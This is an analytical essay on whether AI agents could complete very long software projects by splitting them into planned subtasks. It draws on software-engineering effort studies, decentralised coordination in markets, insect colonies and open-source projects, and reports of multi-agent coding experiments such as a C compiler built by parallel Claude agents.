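For many decisions, a model doesn't need to keep the whole project in view if it has a good summary and a way to look things up. But knowing what to look up is hard, especially when two parts of the project conflict and neither looks wrong on its own.

Checking every design decision against every other can replace some of that knowledge. Suppose the payroll company has written down 1,000 decisions, at 150 tokens each. The list fits easily in one context window, but GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs is a reason not to trust a model to compare them all in one reading. A short program could instead ask a model whether the two decisions in each of the 499,500 pairs conflict. At Fable 5.2's full price, reading the pairs would cost about $1,200. But if the model wrongly reported a conflict in 1% of them, someone would have to deal with about 5,000 false alarms.

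Some conflicts involve three decisions. There are about 166 million possible triples, and reading them all would cost about $600,000. The company could save money by sorting the decisions into 20 topics of 50 and comparing only within each topic, which leaves 24,500 pairs. But it would miss conflicts between topics, such as the one between the salary record and back pay.

Human project leaders don't hold every detail in mind either. Someone running a two-year rewrite of several hundred thousand lines of code relies on summaries, asks the people who know, and looks things up. This loses little if the project is nearly decomposable.

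The usual reply is that human leaders spend months learning what matters. An experienced payroll manager who hears that the new program stores only current salaries immediately thinks of back pay, while a newcomer with the same summary and search tool has no reason to check. The gap between contractors and regular maintainers working on METR's own code roughly indicates how much familiarity can help, although fixing code isn't the same as planning.

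A model can learn some of this in training. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 1,000 recorded runs in which a larger model had acted as the root on unrelated tasks. They focused on the root's job because answering the individual calls is much like ordinary reasoning. Qwen3-8B's scores as a recursive model improved by a median of 28%, so general habits, such as inspecting a text before splitting it, seem to carry over from one kind of task to another. Knowledge of a particular payroll program still has to come from its records or from people who have worked with it.

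If nobody recorded a fact, the planner can sometimes recover it by experiment. It could run the old program on an invented employee hired on 29 February and see what pension the program calculates, if it thinks to try that date. To find out why the company treats those employees that way, it would have to ask someone in payroll.

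## How much shorter planning is than doing the work

A planner that can look up whatever it needs still has to finish the plan, which is a task with a length of its own. The hopeful argument for splitting is that this task is much shorter than the project. If planning takes a fraction f of a project's total hours, a planner with a time horizon of h hours can plan projects of up to

h / f

hours. In METR's November 2026 update, the longest horizon of any public model was 27 hours. If planning takes 5% of a project, a planner with that horizon can handle 540 hours of work, about three months for one person. If planning takes a third, it can handle only 81 hours, or two weeks.

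On these assumptions, AI can complete a project log₂(1/f) doublings sooner by splitting it than by doing it whole. If horizons double every four months, that is about 17 months sooner when f is 5% and about six months sooner when f is a third.

The planner can also split the planning, as in the earlier example of an 80-hour agent planning 1,000 hours of work. With the same fraction f at every layer, k layers reach projects of

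h / f^k

hours. Three layers reach 216,000 hours at 5%, slightly more than 100 person-years, but only 729 hours at one third. For any f below 1, enough layers will reach a project of any length.

### What the extra layers assume

The formula treats planning as being just as easy to split as the work, although much of planning is deciding how the parts fit together. Suppose that a tenth of the planning for any project has to stay with one planner. That tenth must then fit within the planner's horizon, so no number of layers can reach beyond

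h / (0.1 f)

hours. For a 27-hour planner the limit is 5,400 hours if f is 5%, and 810 hours if f is a third. A small core of planning that can't be split is therefore enough to bring back a limit on project length.

The plans in each layer also have to be right. At the 50% success rate METR uses to define its horizons, all three layers are right only one time in eight. This overestimates the chance, because it counts each layer as a single job. In the 216,000-hour project, the three layers contain 1, 20 and 400 planning jobs of 27 hours each.

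Catching errors helps a lot. Suppose a reviewer rejects a share c of bad plans, never rejects a good one, and has every rejected plan redone from scratch. If a fresh plan is good with probability p, an accepted plan is good with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

When p is one half, a reviewer who catches 80% of bad plans raises the chance that a plan is good to 83%, and three layers then succeed 58% of the time. With a reviewer who catches only half of bad plans, three layers succeed 30% of the time. Models reviewing each other's plans may come closer to the lower figure, since Oota and colleagues found that a model's grades for plans barely correlated with success on household chores.

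### How much of a project is planning

The best-known estimate of f comes from Fred Brooks, who led the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s. His rule of thumb in *The Mythical Man-Month* is to schedule one third of a software task for planning, one sixth for coding and half for testing.

Brooks's fractions are shares of the schedule. Planning takes a smaller share of the labour, because fewer people usually work on a project at the start. According to *Amount of Time to Spend on Upstream Prerequisites*, from the programming handbook Code Complete, well-run projects spend 20–30% of their schedule but 10–20% of their effort on requirements, architecture and up-front planning. Effort is the better measure here because METR also measures horizons in working time.

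The software engineer Barry Boehm broke down the effort of building a program by phase, and the USC Center for Software Engineering (2000) used his figures in the manual for COCOMO II, its cost-estimating model. For a program of 512,000 lines, roughly the size of the payroll program, product design takes 17% of the core development effort, detailed design 23%, coding and testing of single units 29%, and integration and testing 31%. On top of that, plans and requirements add 7% and putting the program into use adds 12%. Planning is then about 20% of the total if it ends with product design, or about 40% if it includes detailed design. The manual calls the percentages provisional, and Yang, He and colleagues found considerable deviations from them in the requirements and design phases of 75 industry projects in China.

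*Project implementation time savings using coding agents* (2026) analyses 289 projects in safety-critical software, where developers keep detailed records of their time. Coding took 32% of the time on average, while design, with its reviews and inspections, took around 10–15%.

These figures mostly group hours by project phase, but *Resource Utilization during Software Development* (Zelkowitz, 1988) used weekly records of what staff actually did on 13 projects at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Design took 26% of the effort, without counting any work on requirements.

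| Source | What counts as planning | Share of project | Longest project for a 27-hour planner, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Mythical Man-Month* | Planning | 33% of schedule | 81 hours |
| Code Complete | Requirements, architecture, up-front planning | 10–20% of effort | 135–270 hours |
| USC Center for Software Engineering | Plans, requirements, product design | 20% of effort | 135 hours |
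| USC Center for Software Engineering | The same, plus detailed design | 40% of effort | 68 hours |
| Zelkowitz | Design, in whatever phase it happened | 26% of effort | 104 hours |
| *Project implementation time savings using coding agents* | Design, design reviews and inspections | 10–15% of time | 180–270 hours |

All of these shares are above 5%, but some in engineering more broadly are lower. In the consulting firm Honourcode's *Value of SE* (2013), the median program spent roughly 4% on defining its purpose, requirements and architecture. That may be less than it needed. Honourcode estimated that the best level for all systems engineering, which also includes integration and checking, was 14.4%, while the median program spent 8.5%.

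The best share of effort to spend on planning also seems to grow with the size of the project. *The Effect of Complexity and Value on Architecture Planning* (Waterman, Noble and Allan, 2013) cites work by Boehm in which the best amount of up-front planning rises from about 20% of total effort at 100,000 lines of code to about 40% at ten million. Planning too little also raises costs by a larger percentage on large projects. *The ROI of systems engineering* (Boehm, Valerdi and Honour, 2008) compared projects that put minimal work into defining the architecture and resolving risks with projects that did both very thoroughly. After adjusting for other influences, the difference in cost was 18% for small projects and 92% for very large ones.

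A higher ratio of planning time to working time (f) adds layers to the recursion, but doesn't prevent it unless f is close to 1. To plan 200,000 hours of work, a planner that can handle 27-hour tasks needs three layers if f is 5%, six if it is 20% and ten if it is 40%. If each layer has a 50% chance of being right, all ten would be right about once in a thousand attempts.

### Planning that nobody records as planning

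Companies usually record hours by date, so design work done after the design review counts as coding. On the NASA projects, only 49% of the design work took place in the design phase. Another 34% took place during coding, and the rest during testing. By the percentages in the COCOMO II manual, about 40% of the product-design work on a 128,000-line program comes after the design phase.

The boundary between planning and doing the work is vague. A team can declare planning complete "almost at will", as Brooks put it in *The Mythical Man-Month*, because no test shows whether it is. Management is also hard to classify. Jones points out in *Estimating Software Costs* that it starts with the requirements and runs through the whole project, so phase-by-phase estimates don't account for it well. Almost 29% of the effort on the NASA projects went to a category called "other", which included acceptance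 testing, meetings, training and travel. Some of those meetings were presumably about what to do next. Design was 36% of the effort outside that category.

Even activity records miss the planning that programmers do while they write code. An engineer who spends an hour on the payslip module may spend ten minutes of it deciding whether a correction belongs there or in the tax module. Nobody would record those ten minutes as design. But if the executor can see only the payslip module, the planner has to make that decision.

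f is probably higher when newcomers do the work. Nearly all the figures above come from ordinary projects, where people could stay long enough to learn the system and settle many questions themselves. If each executor starts without knowing the system and leaves after a day, the planner has to settle those questions in advance or answer them as they come up.

Planning late would be less of a problem if mistakes found late were quick to fix. An earlier post on the blog that published *Project implementation time savings using coding agents* covered 7,503 fixes on an avionics project. Mistakes took slightly longer to fix when people found them in a later phase, but this explained only 6% of the variation in repair time, and differences between the people doing the repairs mattered more. That is encouraging for a planner that has to correct its plan along the way. But most of the logged fixes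 took under ten minutes, and many were for typing errors, so they give little idea of how long it would take to fix a mistake like the payroll program's salary format, which affects dozens of modules.

### Two projects, one a hundred times larger

Planning a larger project may also require different skills. Steve Newman of Second Thoughts describes two software projects he helped lead. In 2005, he and two friends spent about four months building Writely, which later became Google Docs. Newman wrote the server, one friend built the toolbar, and the other built the web page that joined the parts. Some of the work was technically difficult, such as keeping a document consistent while several people edited it. But they could keep the whole system in their heads. They fixed problems as they arose and didn't worry about the long-term effects of their decisions.

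The second project, Scalyr, took roughly 100 person-years. Starting in 2011, a team that grew to dozens of engineers spent ten years building a system that searched large amounts of log data for the causes of faults in web applications. Midway through, the largest customer left and the company struggled to find new ones. After months of discussion, its leaders decided that their real advantage was processing large volumes of data quickly and cheaply, which had been a minor detail of the original idea, and they spent the next several years building on it. They had to choose which parts of the system to change, divide the changes into steps the team could manage, and find early tests for the most important assumptions.

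Some of the skills Newman learned were narrower, such as reading a report of the past month's faults and finding one change that would prevent a whole category of them. He says he could not have led Scalyr in 2005, and that the habits that worked for Writely would often have got in the way there.

Newman disputes the forecast that an AI able to split tasks, notice mistakes and plan will move quickly from month-long projects to much longer ones because it only has to apply the same skills repeatedly. In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, he gives a smaller example of why it might not. Someone with two months for a project might sensibly spend the first two weeks trying out several designs or learning a new technique. That might make no sense with only one month, so the longer project calls for an idea that the shorter one doesn't.

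One person's memories of two projects can't show how general this is, and the projects differ in more than size. Writely's first four months were too short for a major customer to come and go. Some of what Newman attributes to scale may instead come from running a business for ten years, and an AI rewriting a payroll program wouldn't have to find customers.

Scalyr's change of strategy also fits the hopeful argument in one respect, because the decision took much less time than the work that depended on it. Newman doesn't say how many people took part in the discussions, but even if five had done nothing else for four months, that would be 20 person-months out of about 1,200, or less than 2%. The hard part was knowing enough about the system and the market to make the decision.

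Newman thinks part of this knowledge builds up in pieces too small to notice. Each subtask an engineer finishes may nudge them slightly towards a new approach, which they eventually reach after twenty or so. If a separate agent does each subtask and then loses its memory, no agent gets more than one nudge. In the payroll rewrite, twenty workers might each find an odd exception in the overtime rules, handle it correctly, and not think it worth reporting. Anyone who had seen all twenty might realise that the company has two kinds of employment contract, which the new program should treat separately.

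Workers' reports would recover some of this, but a vague sense that a module is awkward is harder to write down than a rule about overtime.

### Shorter projects in AI research

One of Newman's readers, who does research on language models, replied that projects in that field last three to four months on average. Even major ones rarely last more than nine months, apart from well-known exceptions such as GPT-4, and the reader considered those highly decomposable too. The reader therefore expected AI research in industry labs to be unusually easy to automate compared with software engineering as a whole, and thought that by 2028 AI could do projects that would take two or three people three to six months.

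Such projects take roughly 1,000 to 3,000 hours. If planning takes 10% of that time, a 27-hour planner needs two or three layers, compared with four for Scalyr. If planning takes a third, it needs four or five, compared with nine for Scalyr. The reader's point therefore makes the recursion much more plausible for AI research, though less so if research has more surprises than ordinary software and therefore a higher f.

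A lab also has to choose its next project in light of the last one, and to combine the results of many projects in one model. This coordination has grown, according to Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and whom Newman quotes. Around the launch of ChatGPT, the later stages of training a model involved two or three well-separated steps. Whole teams now do work that one or two people used to manage, and it all goes into a few models a year. Lambert has moved from ordinary research to predicting what will block the others. If his experience is typical, short projects in AI research depend on a longer one that somebody else is planning.

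### The time it takes to learn to plan

The fraction f measures how long it takes to make a plan, but a planner may need far longer to learn how to make a good one. Suppose planning takes 5% of the payroll rewrite, or 200 of its 4,000 hours, and engineers plan such rewrites well only after working on ten from start to finish. They then need 40,000 hours of experience, 200 times as long as the planning. In general, the ratio of learning time to planning time is n/f, where n is the number of complete projects a planner must learn from, so a lower f makes the ratio larger.

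Scalyr had the same gap. Newman could spot a pattern in a month of faults because he had spent years fixing software and more years with that system, and he learned to run large projects by fumbling through some at Google. A test that gave a planner 27 hours would measure whether the planner could use such judgement, but wouldn't show how it could acquire it.

An AI could learn from other people's projects instead of leading one after another itself, but the records of those projects are incomplete. In *Process vs. Product*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, Newman argued that models learn from finished work and rarely from the process that produced it: "We don't show them writing and editing, we just show them books." A program's code history shows more of that process than the final version does, but it often omits designs that the team discussed and rejected.

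Developers now also train models by having them attempt tasks and adjusting the models after each success or failure. Newman estimates that a model learns roughly one bit of information per attempt. A month-long project takes as much work as about 160 one-hour tasks, so by this estimate a model learns far less from the same amount of work when it practises on long projects. Copies of the model can practise in parallel, and agents usually work faster than people, so the training takes less time, but the amount of work stays the same. The estimate may also be too low, since a model could receive hundreds of test results and corrections over a month. However, these mostly concern pieces of the project, and the model may still not find out whether its plan worked until the end.

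Practice on shorter projects is cheaper, and Kim and colleagues found that it sometimes prepares agents for longer ones. But an agent trained only on projects like Writely would never have to read a month of fault reports from thousands of servers, or decide after five years that the company should sell something else.

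## Coordination without a central planner in markets, insect colonies and open-source software

If people need years to learn how to plan a large project, an arrangement that needs no planner would be very useful. Markets, insect colonies and open-source software projects look like such arrangements. Nobody is in charge of supplying a city with food, termites build nests without an architect, and volunteers who rarely meet have written some of the world's most widely used software. Each has a way to pass information between workers, a way to correct their mistakes, and some rules that existed before the work began.

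### How a shortage spreads through prices

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no single authority can have all the knowledge needed to run an economy. Much of that knowledge is local and short-lived, such as which machine is idle this week or which ship is leaving half empty. Statistics lose it because they lump together goods that differ in place and quality. The people on the spot therefore have to make the decisions, but they also need to know a little about everyone else's needs, which Hayek thought they could learn from prices.

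His example was tin. Suppose five manufacturers each buy 20 tonnes a year at £10 a kilo. A toymaker would switch to another material if tin cost more than £12, a can maker above £18, and the makers of solder, bearings and glass above £25, £40 and £60. A mine closes, and supply falls from 100 tonnes to 60. Sellers run out at £10, so they raise the price until it settles between £18 and £25. By then the toymaker and the can maker have both switched, without needing to know that a mine closed.

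Sellers correct their pricing mistakes when they see unsold stock or empty shelves. If they raise the price too far, to £30, the solder maker also stops buying, and 20 tonnes sit in a warehouse until the price comes down.

Valued at those switching points, the tin the two firms gave up was worth £600,000 to them. If a planner had instead cut every firm's supply by 40%, the firms together would have lost tin worth £1.24 million. To do as well as the market, the planner would need to know all five switching points, which the firms would have good reason to exaggerate.

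The effects continue beyond tin. The can maker buys aluminium, the price of aluminium rises, and a window company that has never bought tin changes to wooden frames. In Hayek's account, the market behaves as a whole because people's limited views overlap, although nobody sees all of it. He didn't think the adjustment was perfect, and he expected it to work less well when prices were rigid.

The price alone is enough here because the can maker doesn't need to know why tin is scarce. In the payroll rewrite, the engineer working on pensions needs to know that the old program stores dates in two formats, and the engineer can't learn that from a price. Prices can help even people who share a goal allocate scarce time, as Wentworth pointed out, but they can't specify an interface.

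The people in a market also plan over long horizons. Opening a new tin mine can take ten years, and somebody has to plan it. Hayek described competition as decentralised planning by many separate people, so he was arguing about who should plan and took for granted that someone would. Trade relies on money, contracts and property, which existed long before the tin shortage. Hayek thought people had stumbled upon the price system without understanding it and had built on habits that worked.

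### Why companies still give orders

Markets coordinate people through prices, but inside companies managers tell employees what to do. Ronald Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, explained the existence of companies by the cost of using markets. As *Coase's theory of the firm* summarises the argument, a business can easily pay a contractor a fixed sum for a well-defined task. When the work keeps changing, paying someone a salary to follow varied instructions, within agreed limits, is cheaper than negotiating a contract for each change.

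The payroll company could hire a contractor for the tax module if it could specify the module's inputs and outputs exactly. But suppose 200 discoveries change the work along the way. If each change took a day to renegotiate, the company would spend 200 days on contracts. A manager who could explain each change to an employee in ten minutes would spend about 33 hours.

So Coase's argument predicts internal planning where tasks are hard to define in advance, which is also where splitting a project is hardest.

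### Building from traces

In 1959 the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the word stigmergy for coordination through traces left in a shared environment, instead of messages or orders. He wanted to explain how termites rebuild a damaged nest when each one seems to ignore the others. Theraulaz and Bonabeau, in *A Brief History of Stigmergy*, describe how termites build pillars:

1. Workers drop pellets of soil at random. The pellets contain pheromone, a chemical that attracts other workers.
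2. By chance, one pile reaches a critical size.
3. Its scent draws more workers, who add more pellets and make the scent stronger.
4. The pile grows into a pillar, in competition with other piles nearby.

The pile itself guides the workers through its scent. Because the scent fades, a pile that few workers visit stops attracting them, and no pillars appear if there are too few builders.

A simple model shows why. Suppose that each visit adds one unit of scent, which halves every ten minutes, and that workers arrive every x minutes. After many visits, each new arrival finds

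r / (1 − r), where r = 2^(−x/10)

units of scent. With a visit every five minutes that is about 2.4 units, and with one every 20 minutes it is a third of a unit. If termites add a pellet only when they find at least one unit, the pile keeps growing only if they come at least every ten minutes.

Fading trails also let some ant colonies choose the nearest of several food sources without any ant comparing the distances. The trail to a distant source disappears between one ant's trip and the next, while the short trail stays fresh.

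Heylighen (2016), in *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I*, writes that traces of earlier work ensure that tasks happen in the right order "without any need for planning, control, or direct interaction". A 1978 experiment by Smith, described by Theraulaz and Bonabeau, shows that this order can break down when a trace appears at the wrong stage. A wasp of the genus *Paralastor* builds a mud funnel over the entrance to its nest in five stages, and the end of each stage triggers the next. After the third stage, Smith made a round hole in the neck of the funnel. The wasp inspected the damage several times and then built a second funnel over the hole, on top of the first, because the hole matched the trigger for starting a funnel and the wasp had no picture of a finished nest to compare it with.

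This wasp lives alone, but Theraulaz and Bonabeau argue that social insects coordinate through the same kind of trigger. Programmers could make a mistake like the wasp's if their rule were to write a module whenever a test fails because one is missing. They would then write a second tax module after someone renamed the first.

The outcome depends heavily on the details of the rules. Paper wasps are about ten times as likely to add a cell to the comb where three walls already stand as where two do. When Theraulaz and Bonabeau simulated wasps that built at every site of either kind they came across, the comb had ragged lobes. When the simulated wasps used the probabilities measured in real ones, the comb was round, as it is in nature.

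Other simulated wasps followed between 12 and 39 rules and built more elaborate nests, some closely resembling those of real species. Each rule linked an arrangement of neighbouring bricks to the type of brick to add. On a grid where each site has 20 neighbours, each either empty or holding one of two types of brick, there are 3^20 possible arrangements, or about 3.5 billion. Following 12 rules is easy, but finding the right 12 among so many possibilities is hard.

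Evolution solved that problem for real insects. Termites have existed for more than 100 million years, and over that time colonies with worse rules left fewer descendants. Like Simon's stable parts, good rules could accumulate without a designer, but only after a great many failures.

### Who wrote the Apache web server

Open-source projects publish their code so that anyone can study it and propose changes. Eric Raymond's *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997) compares them to other self-correcting systems of selfish agents. Raymond had believed that a small group had to design something as complex as an operating system carefully and in isolation. He changed his mind because of Linux, which Linus Torvalds released in 1991 and volunteers around the world extended. His best-known claim is that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people look at the code, someone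 will find each problem easy.

Raymond's account includes a coordinator, who has to lead without coercion. Raymond also thought it would be very hard to start a project from nothing this way, and that volunteers need some working code to improve.

Mockus, Fielding and Herbsleb (2000), in *A Case Study of Open Source Software Development*, checked such claims against the records of Apache, which then ran more than half of all websites. Of the 388 people who contributed code, the 15 most active made over 83% of the changes and wrote 88% of the added lines. In two commercial projects with about 100 developers each, the top 15 wrote 68% and 33% of the added lines. By this measure, Apache depended more heavily on a few people than the commercial projects did.

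The work of finding bugs was spread much more widely. About 3,060 people reported problems, and the 15 most active sent only 5% of the reports. Fixing bugs fell in between, with the top 15 programmers writing 66% of the changes made in response to reports.

Mockus and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how much each person's work interacts with everyone else's. Reporting a bug can't damage anyone else's code, and many repairs carry little risk of doing so. New features do interact, so the people who write them need to know in some detail what the others are doing. Mockus and colleagues expected such a core group to reach its limit at 10 to 15 people. Larger projects would have to divide into several smaller ones, with strict rules about who controls which code.

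The evidence for Raymond's claim about bugs is mixed. The Apache project resolved half of all reports within a day, but 85% of reports led to no change in the code or documentation. After release, Apache had 2.64 defects per thousand added lines, while four commercial products had between 0.1 and 0.7. Those products had gone through system testing, which Apache lacked, and probably had far fewer users to find faults. Before system testing, the three commercial products with available data had defect rates more than twice Apache's.

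### What the core group did

None of Apache's core developers could regularly give the project large blocks of time, so they were a little like short-stint workers. They communicated only by email and kept a shared file of urgent problems, open issues and release plans. Anyone could read the old messages and see every change.

But they had experience working on the project together. New members of the group had usually contributed for more than six months before the others voted them in, so they remembered a great deal that was not in the files. Of the 42 most frequently changed source files, 40 had at least two people who had each made more than a tenth of the changes, so if one person left, somebody else usually knew the code.

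Much of the group's work was accepting or refusing changes. According to Mockus and colleagues, choosing the solution that best suited the server as a whole was usually harder than finding one, since a repair that worked for one user might fail on other kinds of computer. Members reviewed each other's changes and voted when they disagreed. For each release, one of the more experienced developers volunteered to decide which problems had to be fixed beforehand and when the code was stable enough. Judging a proposed change well took long familiarity with the program, even if the change could be read in ten minutes.

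Before development started, the founders agreed on how to make decisions. In July 1995, a few months after they began, they replaced the old server code with a new architecture by Robert Thau, one of the developers. It kept the essential functions in a small core and put optional features in separate modules. Outsiders later wrote well over 100 further modules, many of them longer than the core.

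Other projects have organised themselves differently. The same researchers studied the Mozilla web browser in 2002, and AcaWiki's *Two case studies of open source software development* describes it as a hybrid that used more of the coordination methods of industrial projects. O'Reilly's *The Mozilla Project* says managing the project and its people was "always a given". *The social structure of Free and Open Source software development* found that communication was highly centralised in some projects but not in others, and tended to be less centralised in larger teams.

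Projects can also assign responsibility explicitly. *Automated Code Review Assignments* (2025) examines a feature of the code-hosting site GitHub that lets a project list the owners of each part of its code, whether or not they wrote any of it.

### Why open-source programs come in separate parts

Volunteers can work separately only if the program's design allows it. In 2006, MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin mapped which parts of Linux and Mozilla depend on each other. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* reports that Linux was more modular than the first version of Mozilla, which the company Netscape had developed. After a redesign, Mozilla became more modular than Linux. The researchers warn that a company that opens its code to volunteers probably won't attract them unless the design lets them contribute.

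A later paper, *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012), matched open-source programs with commercial ones that did the same job. For each program, it measured the average share of files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through other files.

| Type of program | Open source | Commercial |
|---|---|---|
| Financial management | GnuCash, 7.7% | MyBooks, 47.1% |
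| Word processor | AbiWord, 8.3% | StarWriter, 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric, 23.6% | StarCalc, 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux, 7.2% | Solaris, 22.6% |
| Operating system, matched for size | Linux, 7.2% | XNU, 24.8% |
| Database | MySQL, 11.3% | Berkeley DB, 43.2% |

The pair matched for size, Linux and XNU (part of Apple's operating systems), had about 1,000 files each. A change to one file could affect about 74 files on average in Linux and about 247 in XNU. A newcomer to Linux therefore had much less to understand before changing anything.

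Gnumeric was the exception among the open-source programs. One person had made almost 40% of its changes, and four people had made about 70%. It seems that a small group can manage with a more tangled program, or that a tangled program keeps the group small.

MacCormack and colleagues give several explanations for the pattern. Developers who rarely talk to each other may create fewer links between their parts of the code. Designers who want volunteers may choose a modular structure on purpose. Volunteers may also join only projects that are easy to work on, so that tangled projects never grow. The sample includes only large, successful projects, so it can't be used to count how many failed in this way.

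The balance may also change as a project ages. The first version of Linux had only 45 components, and its early success depended on how Torvalds arranged them. Twenty years later, other people had written 95% of the code, and the researchers think the way those people worked had probably become the larger influence on the design.

### Completing a specified project

Useful order is easier to produce when nobody has specified exactly what it should be. In the tin example, any allocation that sent the metal to the firms that needed it most would have succeeded. But the payroll company needs one particular program, and other software would not meet that need, however good it was.

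Markets deliver specified goods, but usually because a customer orders them and a company plans the work. Termites reliably build their species' kind of nest, and getting a different one would require changing the rules they follow. Someone who wanted a square nest would have to work out which rules produce it, which could be as hard as planning the nest itself.

Open-source projects come closer to the payroll case. The Apache group had a working server to copy. After Thau designed the new architecture, the group moved all the old server's features to it, added many new ones, and released version 1.0 within about six months. Linux also drew on an existing system, Unix. An existing system like these shows developers the goal and gives them a way to check the result, as ready-made tests do. But nobody in 1991 specified most of what Linux can do today.

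Volunteers also choose their own tasks, so dull ones may go undone indefinitely. A group working on the next version of the Internet Protocol solved the interesting problems, then stalled for a long time because nobody took up the routine work that remained. A payroll program isn't finished until it handles people hired on 29 February, even if writing that rule is dull.

### Where the planning went

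Someone who thinks that long projects need a long-horizon planner can accept all of these cases and reply that the workers can be short-sighted only because the planning had already happened somewhere else. Markets rely on contracts and property, which people developed over centuries. The termites' rules evolved through the failure of countless colonies. Apache had Thau's architecture, a process agreed in advance, and a core group that stayed for years.

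Using selection instead of a planner takes a lot of labour when someone wants a single result. If one in 20 unplanned attempts at the 4,000-hour payroll rewrite succeeded, the company would need 20 attempts on average, or 80,000 hours. That is within Greenblatt's cap of 100 times the normal labour, and AI labour may be cheap enough to make it worthwhile. But the company would also have to recognise the good attempt. All 20 might pass their tests in the first month, and the ones with the wrong salary format might not fail until the ninth.

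The opposing case is that the source of the foresight matters a great deal. If it can come from a protocol or an early design, nobody has to keep track of the whole project during the work. Thau's architecture was ready within about five months of the project's start, and hundreds of people then built on it, most of whom had no part in designing it. Protocols take even less effort, because a new project can copy them. Any team can adopt code review, voting and a shared list of open problems in an afternoon, without repeating the years of trial and error behind them.

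## What long-running AI agents have shown in practice

Groups of AI agents now write software much as the Apache volunteers did, in a shared codebase that any of them can read and change. Since early 2026, several such groups have worked for days or weeks on programs that would take people months. The people who set them up have described who chose the subtasks, who combined the results and when a person stepped in. Their accounts give some idea of how much long-horizon planning these projects needed and where it came from.

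### Two hours of instructions for months of work

Ryan Greenblatt based his report that agents could do months of software engineering partly on his own tests with Anthropic's early-2026 models. He gave his scaffold two large software projects and judged that the agents did 3 to 12 months' worth of useful human work. In one project, they beat or nearly beat a large closed-source program in some respects, but their version lacked features and had bugs. In the other, they produced something impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind. The code quality was low.

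Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing instructions on what to aim for, how to measure progress and what infrastructure to use. The agents then chose the subtasks and combined the results themselves. He sometimes had to remind them of their priorities, tell them to keep going or ask them to clean up their code. Two hours is at most 0.4% of three months' work, a far smaller share than people spend planning ordinary projects. But the agents did plenty of planning too, and earlier programs of the same kind had already settled many questions about what to build.

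Greenblatt thinks the agents did so well because they could check their work with little effort. They write a set of tests, change the program, run the tests again and fix whatever fails. If an agent gets confused or makes a bad choice, the tests usually reveal it soon, so few mistakes are critical. For software tasks that take little effort to check and need few new ideas, he estimated that the 50% time horizon was about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. He expects this loop to help less with programs that are hard to build in small steps, such as those that run on many machines at once.

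The same scaffold did much worse at improving a piece of AI research that people had already optimised well. Greenblatt estimated its progress at a few days to a little over a week of a strong professional's work. The agents were poor at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue, so they mostly made small adjustments. On fairly straightforward AI safety projects, they managed pieces of work that would take a person a day to a few weeks, and their biggest weakness was poor judgement. He could partly compensate by having them work more thoroughly, which meant doing a lot of low-value work.

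Greenblatt expects that a person could help such a project a lot by giving the agents 15 minutes of advice a day. Many of their mistakes came from losing sight of the bigger picture, and someone who knew little about the project could have spotted them. If he is right, a planner can be valuable without following the work closely, though he found that the agents weren't very good at using advice.

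### Sixteen agents without a planner

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described a project in which no agent acted as planner. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted a program that translates code in the language C into instructions a processor can run, and that could handle the whole of Linux. He set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work in a loop:

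1. An agent claims a task by adding a small file to a shared folder. If two agents claim the same task, the second has to choose another.
2. The agent does the task, merges the other agents' changes with its own, and removes its claim.
3. The scaffold starts a fresh copy, which reads the project's notes and chooses a new task.

Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler for just under $20,000. It could build a working version of Linux for three types of processor, and it passed 99% of most compiler test suites. Even if all the agents ran day and night, the average session lasted less than three hours.

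Each agent usually took the next most obvious problem. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. As long as hundreds of tests were failing for different reasons, the agents could easily divide the work. They got stuck when they tried to compile Linux, because that was one giant task. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes.

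Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, to help the agents make progress again. He wrote software that compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the new compiler. If the result worked, the bug wasn't in the files compiled with the new compiler. If it failed, an agent could switch some of those files back to GCC and try again. When one file out of 1,000 is at fault, halving the set of possible files each time finds it in about ten tries. Agents could then fix different bugs in different files, although some pairs of files failed only in combination and needed a further search.

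Carlini acted as a planner when he saw that the agents were duplicating effort and found a way to split a task that had seemed indivisible. He stepped in again near the end, when new features kept breaking old ones, and added automatic checks to stop agents from submitting such changes.

The compiler had serious faults. Carlini writes that the programs it produced ran more slowly with every optimisation on than GCC's did with none, and that its own code was far below an expert's standard. It also needed GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. He tried hard to fix several of these problems, but the repairs often broke something else. *The Claude C Compiler*, by Willison, cites a review by Chris Lattner, creator of the widely used compiler Clang, who was generally impressed but called it a "competent textbook implementation", like something a strong team of undergraduates might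 produce.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post was harsher, citing a comparison in which the compiler was more than 100,000 times slower than a real one. That slowdown can't be typical of the programs it produces, because Carlini reports that it can compile and run the video game Doom. With that slowdown, if a frame normally takes a thousandth of a second to draw, it would take 100 seconds.

The project is evidence against the strictest claim about planners, that their time horizon must match the length of the project. METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and nobody gave the agents a schedule of subtasks. But the agents had test suites that other people had built over many years, and a person who noticed when they were stuck.

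### Why Cursor gave its agents planners

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, had less success with agents of equal rank. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, from January 2026, describes agents that claimed tasks in a shared file, with a lock to stop two of them from editing it at once. The agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. A version without locks was more robust, but the agents kept to small, safe changes, and none took charge of the difficult parts.

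Carlini's agents may have avoided this because of their tests. Once the easy tests pass, only hard ones are left, whereas an agent without such a list can always find another small improvement to make in a large program. This is only a guess, because the two companies also used different models and different ways of claiming tasks.

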